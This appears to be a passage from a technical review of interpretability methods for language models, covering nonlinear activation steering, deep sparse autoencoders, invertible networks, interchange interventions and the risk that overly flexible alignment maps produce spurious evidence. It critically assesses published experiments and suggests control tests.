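Oozeer and colleagues used the same four tasks as the spline experiments. In the table, "unnaturalness" is the distance between the steered outputs and natural ones along the path, so lower is better. The last two columns give the target answer's probability at the end of the path, which was the same for the straight line and the spline.

| Task | Unnaturalness, straight line | Unnaturalness, spline | Unnaturalness, GAGA | Target probability, straight line and spline | Target probability, GAGA |
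|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.0085 | 0.049 | 0.202 |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 0.128 | 0.467 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 0.138 | 0.785 |

GAGA's paths were about 12 times as natural as the better baseline's on weekdays and 2.4 times as natural on months, but less natural than both baselines' on letters and ages. On every task, the target was more probable at the end of GAGA's paths than at the end of the baselines'. On letters, however, the target was the most likely answer at the end of only 48% of GAGA's paths, against 42% for the baselines, so the paper's claim that GAGA reliably reaches the target is too strong for that task.

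GAGA's higher target probabilities come from how much of the activation it replaces. It replaced all 4,096 entries, while the baselines replaced only the part in 64 main directions and kept the rest of the original prompt's activation. Better paths can't explain the difference, because the optimiser keeps the endpoints fixed. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unequal and call the advantage "partly an architectural choice".

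The same difference could explain the natural paths on weekdays and months. They also trained autoencoders in the 64-dimensional space, including some that learned from output distances, and all 22 runs steered about as poorly as the straight line. They credit GAGA's success to working in the full space and learning from the model's outputs, and leave open whether a lower-dimensional version could work with better training. But the result could equally be explained by GAGA replacing all 4,096 dimensions, with the geometry contributing little. Steering along a straight line through all 4,096 dimensions would distinguish the two explanations, and they list that control as future work.

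The spline baseline also performed unusually badly. In the original experiments by Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, the spline's outputs were far more natural than the straight line's, but here the two were almost equal on weekdays. Oozeer and colleagues used 21 phrasings of each weekday question, so 64 directions probably left out more of the variation than in the original.

To check the substitute, they computed the exact output metric for weekdays. The resulting paths differed from GAGA's by only 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints, but took about 3 minutes per pair to compute instead of 30 seconds. Both searches start from the straight line, however, so the paths would also agree if neither had moved far from it. The lack of a straight-line control therefore limits this check too.

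They suggest that the results on letters and ages are poor because the baselines barely move the model and so look natural. This doesn't fit ages well, because every baseline path there ended with the target as the most likely answer. Another possible explanation is the metric. In square-root coordinates, putting all the probability on one day gives a vector of length 1, and the vectors for any two different days are perpendicular. Shifting probability directly from Monday to Thursday covers a distance of 1.57, while passing through Tuesday and Wednesday covers three times that. If the model can produce a mixture of Monday and Thursday, the shortest path skips the days in between, which the naturalness score penalises. On ages, GAGA's paths visited 14% of the intermediate values, while the spline visited 95%.

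### Why this is not clamping

GAGA has few latents, which are dense (most of them are usually nonzero), and nobody names them individually. The experimenter picks two activations and moves from one to the other, so the method has no equivalent of clamping a single latent, such as one for a bridge, while leaving the others alone.

Applying the decoder-induced metric G to a sparse dictionary would also take some care. PolySAE on GPT-2 small has 16,384 latents and 768 outputs, so at every code, many combinations of small changes to the latents cancel out in the output, and G assigns them zero length. Computing G over only the active latents can avoid this, but then the path can't switch on a new latent, which steering usually requires.

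### Sparse autoencoders with multilayer decoders

*Sparse Coding with Multi-Layer Decoders using Variance Regularization* (2021) trained sparse coding models with neural network decoders on images and visualised the features they learned. For language models, the clearest example is the blog post *Deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too* (Abraham, 2025), which adds dense layers on both sides of the sparse layer.

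With one dense layer after the sparse code, the decoder has the form

D(z) = b + U · ReLU(Vz + c)

where U and V are weight matrices and b and c are offsets. As long as an edit doesn't switch any of the hidden ReLU units on or off, it adds a fixed direction, as in a linear dictionary. Once units start switching, the direction changes.

Suppose one hidden unit computes ReLU(z₁ − 2z₂). Raising z₁ from 0 to 1 increases the unit's output by 1 if z₂ is 0, but has no effect if z₂ is 1. Raising z₁ from 0 to 10 increases the output by 10 or 8 respectively, so z₂ matters much less. In general, a large enough clamp forces every hidden unit that the latent feeds on or off, whatever the other latents' values. Any further increase then adds the same vector in every context. Extreme clamps therefore make this decoder behave more like a linear one, whereas in PolySAE they make the cubic terms dominate.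 Experimenters looking for context dependence in this decoder should use ordinary latent values.

Abraham trained three autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, each with 24,576 latents, 128 of them active. One was an ordinary SAE, one had a dense layer of 1,536 units on each side of the latents, and one had two dense layers on each side. Abraham used language models to score how interpretable the latents were, with much the same method as Wang and colleagues. The deep versions scored at least as well as the ordinary SAE and slightly better on one of two tests. In a separate comparison with 12,288 latents, a deep version also reconstructed activations better at the same sparsity, as expected of a more flexible model.

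The interpretability scores depend only on when a latent is active, so they test the encoder and not the effect of an edit. They are also hard to compare across depths, because deeper versions had more *dead* latents, which hadn't been active in the last 1.5 million inputs. Abraham lists ablation as future work and expects that most people would at first guess it wouldn't change the model's behavior predictably. Abraham also concedes that the extra layers make it harder to see how latents relate to the rest of the model.

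Abraham suggests that the dense encoder layers may group linear features that tend to occur together, and that the decoder may ungroup them. If so, ablating one deep latent would resemble ablating a small set of ordinary SAE latents, which would make the edits easier to understand.

Other designs keep edits simpler. In a comment on the post, Abraham describes an early trial with extra layers only in the encoder, so the decoder stays linear and its directions stay fixed. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, send each activation to one of several small "expert" SAEs, mainly to reduce training compute. Changing a latent in the chosen expert moves the output along a fixed direction, as long as the choice of expert is held fixed. Latents in the other experts have no effect, so an experimenter who wants to clamp one has to override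 the routing.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* warns that giving a decoder unlimited expressive power leads to trivial solutions that can't be interpreted. In the extreme case, a decoder could memorise its training activations and assign each one a number. A single latent holding that number would then reconstruct every training activation perfectly, but raising the latent from 17 to 18 would replace one activation with an unrelated one.

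### The missing intervention test

No published experiment appears to clamp or ablate latents through an SAE's multilayer decoder and compare the effect with that of a matched linear decoder. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, an ICML 2025 paper on data that lie on several manifolds, covers language-model activations but reports reconstruction and sparsity rather than the effects of interventions.

Claflin's clamping test comes closest, since the component that corrects the SAE's reconstruction includes a small network. But the test has a problem besides its choice of feature, because the interaction between formality and emotion had similar p-values whether Claflin set the feature to −4 times its value (0.027), to zero (0.026) or to 4 times its value (0.040). Something common to all three runs, such as replacing the activation with its reconstruction, could produce the same pattern. Reporting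 how the interaction's size and sign change with the clamp, relative to an unclamped reconstruction, would help to rule this out.

Claflin also trained the SAE and its correction together, which reduced the reconstruction error from 0.275 to 0.162. The clamping results come from the version with separate training, so they don't show whether joint training makes latents easier to edit.

A useful first test, which wouldn't require running the language model, is to ablate one latent from Abraham's deep SAE on many inputs where it is active and compare the directions of the resulting changes in the decoder's output, D(z′) − D(z). If the directions nearly coincide, the decoder is close to linear for that latent, and a single steering vector would be enough. If they differ, an experimenter could undo the rescaling that Abraham applies before encoding, add each input's change to the model's activation,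 and compare its effect with that of the average change scaled to the same length. Even then, some interaction between latents may arise in later layers, as Ma and colleagues found with linear decoders.

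## Invertible networks, and what a successful edit proves

A network decoder only approximately reverses its encoder, so anyone who edits a latent has to decide what to do with the reconstruction error. An *invertible network* leaves no such error. It is a network f that turns an activation into a code of the same length, and that an experimenter can run exactly backwards. To shift latent i by s, the experimenter encodes the activation, changes the latent and inverts the network:

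x′ = f⁻¹(f(x) + s·eᵢ)

Here eᵢ has a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, and f⁻¹ is the decoder. Since f⁻¹(f(x)) is exactly x, replacing the activation with the decoder's output for the edited code gives the same result as adding only the change that the edit makes to that output.

Most networks lose information, so an invertible one needs a special structure. A common design splits the activation into two halves. It adds a function of the second half to the first, then a function of the new first half to the second. Subtracting the same quantities in the opposite order undoes this. The two functions can be ordinary neural networks and don't need to be invertible.

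A small example with two entries is

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂ − x₁²), with inverse f⁻¹(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂ + z₁²)

Raising z₁ by 1 moves the activation from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and from (3, 9) to (4, 16). Both edits follow the parabola traced by the decoder D(z) = (z, z²), but f also handles activations off the parabola. For the activation (0, 0.5), z₂ is 0.5, its height above the curve. The same edit moves it to (1, 1.5), which is still 0.5 above the curve. A one-latent autoencoder for the parabola would leave that 0.5 in the reconstruction error.

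If f is linear, so that f(x) = Wx, the edit becomes

x′ = x + s·W⁻¹eᵢ

This adds a fixed direction, column i of W⁻¹, to every activation, which is ordinary steering. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same general form for its edits and recovers linear steering as this special case.

The design gives up sparsity. An invertible network for GPT-2 small has 768 latents, one per entry of the activation, while PolySAE has 16,384. If the model represents more than 768 concepts in its activations, as the superposition hypothesis holds, they can't all have their own latent. Most latents are also nonzero on most inputs, so ablation has no clear meaning. Setting z₂ to zero in the example moves the activation onto the parabola, which may or may not remove a concept.

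Exact inversion doesn't keep edits on the activation manifold either. The inverse maps every code, including codes that no input produces, to some activation. Re-encoding that activation can't reveal this, because f(f⁻¹(z′)) equals z′ for any edited code z′.

### Steering with an invertible network

Nguyen and Le (2026) apply this design to language models in *Beyond Linear Activation Steering*, using a method called INNSteer. They train a small invertible network to map activations into a space where a linear edit can more easily control a behavior. While the model runs, they encode each activation, shift the code and use the network's inverse to map it back to an activation.

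In the reported experiments, INNSteer controlled behavior better than linear, transport-based and nonlinear steering methods across several model families, traits and safety benchmarks, while largely preserving fluency. Transport-based methods learn to move one set of activations onto another. The result favors INNSteer as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of nonlinearity, because steering vectors computed from mean differences or a linear probe also differ from INNSteer in how they are trained. The closest control would be a linear f trained on the same data with the same objective.

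*Diffeomorphic Hidden-State Steering* (2026) studies networks that learn to imitate an expert's actions. It steers them by rescaling latents instead of shifting them, and compares a nonlinear invertible map with a linear baseline built from PCA. The linear map moves the network's internal state along fixed directions, while the nonlinear map's directions depend on the current state.

### Maps trained to make an edit succeed

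Researchers also use invertible maps to test hypotheses about how a model works. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues show that, with a powerful enough map, a hypothesis can pass such a test even when the model can't do the task at all.

The hypothesis is a simple algorithm with one internal variable. In one task, the prompt introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". The variable records whether the giver was named first or second, and the algorithm then outputs the other name.

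To test whether a model has this variable, the experimenter performs an interchange intervention with two prompts, a *base* and a *source*. They encode both activations with f, copy a block of latents from the source's code into the base's, decode the edited code with the inverse of f, and let the model continue. Suppose the giver is second in the base but first in the source. If the block holds the variable, the model should now answer "Kristi" instead of "Juana". The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of held-out pairs on which the model's answer matches the algorithm's prediction.

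Nobody knows in advance which latents hold the variable, so, as in DAS, the experimenter fixes the block's size and position and trains f, with the model frozen, until the swaps produce the predicted answers. DAS restricts f to a rotation, which is linear, while Sutter and colleagues also used nonlinear networks for f.

In either case, f learns from the same kind of answers that later count as success in the test. A sparse autoencoder learns only to reconstruct activations, so it can't fit those answers during training. Geiger (2025) treats DAS, sparse autoencoders and steering within one theory of causal abstraction, but the methods differ in whether they learn from such answers.

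### Why an unrestricted map can always succeed

Sutter and colleagues prove that for any algorithm and any network that satisfy five assumptions, some invertible map makes every swap between inputs agree with the algorithm. The assumptions are:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
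- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Suppose there are two inputs, and f gives them the codes (0, 0) and (1, 1). Swapping the second input's first latent into the first input's code gives (1, 0), which neither input has. The inverse map has to send (0, 0) and (1, 1) back to their original activations, but it can send (1, 0) to any activation not already in use. By the third assumption, some activation makes the network give whatever answer the algorithm predicts, so an unrestricted map can send (1, 0) there. With more inputs, it can do the same for every swap, like a lookup table.

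The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely give different inputs different activations, ignoring rounding. The third assumption can fail in theory, because a language model with a large vocabulary may be unable to make some tokens the most likely output, but they argue this seems rare in practice.

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting. How far this applies to maps that researchers train is therefore an empirical question.

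### Success on models that can't do the task

The first experiments used a small network that takes four groups of numbers and decides whether "the first two are equal" has the same truth value as "the last two are equal". After training, it was right more than 99% of the time. The main hypothesis was that the network works out separately whether each pair is equal, then compares the two results.

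With a rotation, interchange accuracy fell substantially at the third layer, which suggested that the two equalities were easier to find in earlier layers. With a ten-layer invertible network, accuracy was close to perfect at every layer, so the apparent difference between layers disappeared. The most complex maps even reached more than 80% accuracy at the first layer of networks with random, untrained weights.

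Every map failed for one hypothesis, that the network copies the first group of numbers into a variable and computes the answer from there. Accuracy stayed around 50%, which is chance for a yes-or-no answer. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their invertible network, since the activations do seem to contain the first group. So in practice, a trained map doesn't fit every algorithm to every network.

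They then tested the name task on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, intervening at the middle layer. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Nonlinear maps nevertheless aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and did so perfectly when the models' weights were still random. After training, the alignment was less accurate for the two smallest models, possibly because their activations had become concentrated in a few directions.

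The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training and even before the first step. One- and two-layer maps reached perfect accuracy only later in training. A linear map came close only once the model was fully trained, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

In a random model, the map must do most of the computation. Random weights still give different prompts different activations, so f can extract the names and their order. The later layers turn different activations into different outputs, so f⁻¹ can output an activation that produces the right name. Without a swap, f⁻¹ returns the original activation, so the model's answer is as poor as before. The model therefore appears to follow the algorithm only when the experimenter intervenes.

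Like an edit that works through a hidden pathway, such a map may still be useful for controlling the model, but its success isn't evidence that the model itself uses the variable.

### Equal reconstruction, different edits

A dictionary trained only on reconstruction can't fit the desired answers in this way. However, choosing latents by their effect on the output, as Wang and colleagues do, brings back a milder form of the problem. Training on reconstruction also leaves open what an edit to one latent does.

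Compare the earlier map, f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂ − x₁²), with a map that leaves the activation unchanged. Both reconstruct every activation perfectly, and in both, the first latent is x₁. It has the same value on every input, so a person who labels it from the texts that activate it would give it the same label. Yet the same edit has different effects:

| Map | Code for (1, 1) | Activation after raising the first latent by 1 |
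|---|---|---|
| Unchanged activation | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| f | (1, 0) | (2, 4) |

The results differ because editing one latent holds the others fixed, which means x₂ in the unchanged map and the height above the parabola in f. The effect of editing a latent therefore depends on how the other latents are defined, even when the edited latent is the same in both maps.

An experimenter can take any invertible function h, relabel every code z as h(z), and adjust the decoder to undo h first, without changing the reconstructions. If the decoder has to remain linear, h must also be linear, apart from an added constant. A sufficiently flexible nonlinear decoder can undo almost any h.

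Sparsity doesn't fully remove this freedom. If two latents z₁ and z₂ are never negative, we can keep z₁ and replace z₂ with w₂ = z₂(1 + z₁). Because w₂ is zero exactly when z₂ is, every code keeps the same number of active latents. But when z₂ is active, raising z₁ while holding w₂ fixed lowers z₂. For example, if z₁ and z₂ both start at 1, then w₂ is 2, and raising z₁ to 3 lowers z₂ to 0.5. A penalty on the size of the latents might favor one version over the other, but not necessarily the one that matches the model.

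The same ambiguity affects comparisons between a network and an algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that an invertible relabelling preserves an exact match between them, as long as the interventions are translated too. An exact match therefore doesn't determine which part of the network represents which variable.

### Assumptions that make the latents recoverable

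Nonlinear *independent component analysis* (ICA) studies when data determine the latents behind an unknown nonlinear mixture. Assuming that the latents are statistically independent isn't enough to determine them. Suppose two independent latents follow normal distributions with mean zero and equal variance, so that a plot of their values forms a round cloud. If we rotate each point around the center by an angle that depends on its distance from the center, the distribution of points doesn't change. The new coordinates are therefore also independent, and we can't tell from the data which pair is the original.

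Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite proofs that latents cannot be recovered without labels or additional structure. They apply this to sparse autoencoders, noting that interpretable latents are not necessarily unique or the right ones.

One source of structure is an auxiliary variable, such as the time or setting in which each data point arose. In the example, suppose the first latent varies more in one setting than in another, so that the cloud is round in one and stretched in the other. The twist would generally make the latents dependent in the stretched cloud, which rules it out. For language models, the auxiliary variable could be the language or source of a text, but this would help only with latents whose distributions change enough between languages or sources.

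Paired data can also help. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of samples that differ in some unknown set of concepts. With varied enough pairs, these autoencoders recover the concepts that change, up to their order and scale. The autoencoders can't separate sentiment from topic, for example, if the two always change together.

Another approach restricts the decoder, as additive decoders do. Zheng and colleagues penalise the number of connections between latents and outputs rather than fixing the decoder's formula. A latent is connected to an output if the corresponding entry of the decoder's Jacobian is nonzero at some code. In the example above, the decoder for the unchanged map has two connections, while f⁻¹ has three because its first latent affects both outputs. Minimising the penalty would therefore select the unchanged map. Recovering every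 latent still requires the true pattern of connections to be varied enough.

That pattern depends on the basis in which we write the activation. If a model stores concepts along arbitrary directions, nearly every latent affects nearly every entry, so there is little variety in the connections to exploit. Their theory also assumes a smooth decoder that gives different codes different outputs. Like the theorem on additive decoders, it therefore doesn't cover a dictionary with far more latents than outputs, but it could apply to an invertible network. We can rarely verify any of these assumptions for real activations, a problem Zheng and colleagues acknowledge for the field in general.

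### Restricting the map

The simplest reply to the dilemma is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is good reason to think the relevant features are linear. They lean toward linear maps because, in their Pythia results, the linear map's accuracy followed the model's own performance, but they say they can't justify the preference formally. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model on the task.

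*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives some support for the restriction. It reports that no pretrained language model was then known to represent a causal variable nonlinearly, although some small networks trained on artificial tasks were. The lack of known cases may be partly because researchers had rarely used nonlinear methods to look for them. The paper also notes a similar dispute in neuroscience, where some researchers consider linear maps from brain activity to model features too permissive and others too restrictive.

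*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines representations using only linear maps that can't lengthen any vector. This prevents a map from turning a small signal into a large one, but more than one map may still qualify.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping team, shows that linearity isn't a sufficient safeguard. It describes a hypothetical language model with an extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no connection to later layers. The model chooses between "is" and "are" using a separate direction for grammatical number. A linear map can combine the neuron with this direction and make gender appear to control the verb.

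Suppose that in their example the gender neuron is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and the number direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man" is then (−3, −1) and "the woman" is (3, −1). The swap replaces only the part of the man's activation along the diagonal (1, 1) with the woman's. This part is (−2, −2) for the man and (1, 1) for the woman, so the swap adds (3, 3) to the man's activation and gives (0, 2). The number entry is now positive, so the model writes "are", although it never uses gender to choose a verb. A swap between two women would add nothing and leave "is" in place, so in this example, testing pairs of the same gender would expose the mistake.

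They call such a combination a *parasite feature*. They report that DAS found parasite features in pretrained models, in subject–verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, the direction that changed the output was normally dormant, but here the model uses the corresponding direction on ordinary inputs, so a check for unusual activity may miss the problem.

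### Tests that separate the map from the model

Held-out data can expose a spurious map only if they change something the map relies on. In the main experiments of Sutter, Minder and colleagues, the trained maps worked on new prompts, but accuracy was low when the training and test prompts used different sets of names. The maps had apparently learned how to handle particular names rather than a general variable for their order. A test on new names can reject some spurious maps, but a parasite feature that detects gender in general could still work on new male and female names.

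Fitting the map to a model with random weights shows what the map can achieve alone. For the largest Pythia model, the eight-layer map was nearly perfect both before and after the model was trained, so its success on the trained model is no evidence that the model learned the algorithm. The model might still contain the variable, but this map is too powerful to show whether it does. The linear map did well only after the model was trained, so its result is more informative. Fitting the same map to an algorithm that the model clearly doesn't use, such as choosing the verb by gender, gives a similar control without changing the model.

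Researchers who study probes faced the same trade-off. A powerful probe can itself learn a concept from an activation, even if the model never uses that concept. Researchers responded by measuring how much a probe can memorise, or by reporting its accuracy together with its complexity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues point out that researchers never agreed on a solution, and they expect a similar trade-off for alignment maps.

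A claim should also cover only what the experiment tested. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an activation edit that makes a model refuse. The experiment shows that this edit changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that it acts on the model's only mechanism for refusal or that it will work against new attempts to bypass the model's safeguards.

A more demanding test is whether the model computes with the edited value. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a case where researchers write a new value into a model's internal state and the model then applies a known operation to it. It also compares steering with inserting an activation that the model produced on a suitable prompt.

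An experimenter could use the same idea to test a nonlinear latent for the days of the week. They would train the map only on prompts that ask for the next day, then change the latent from Monday to Thursday on prompts that ask for the day three days later. If the model computes with the edited day, it should answer "Sunday". If the map had only learned to produce the next day's name, the edit would make the model answer "Friday".
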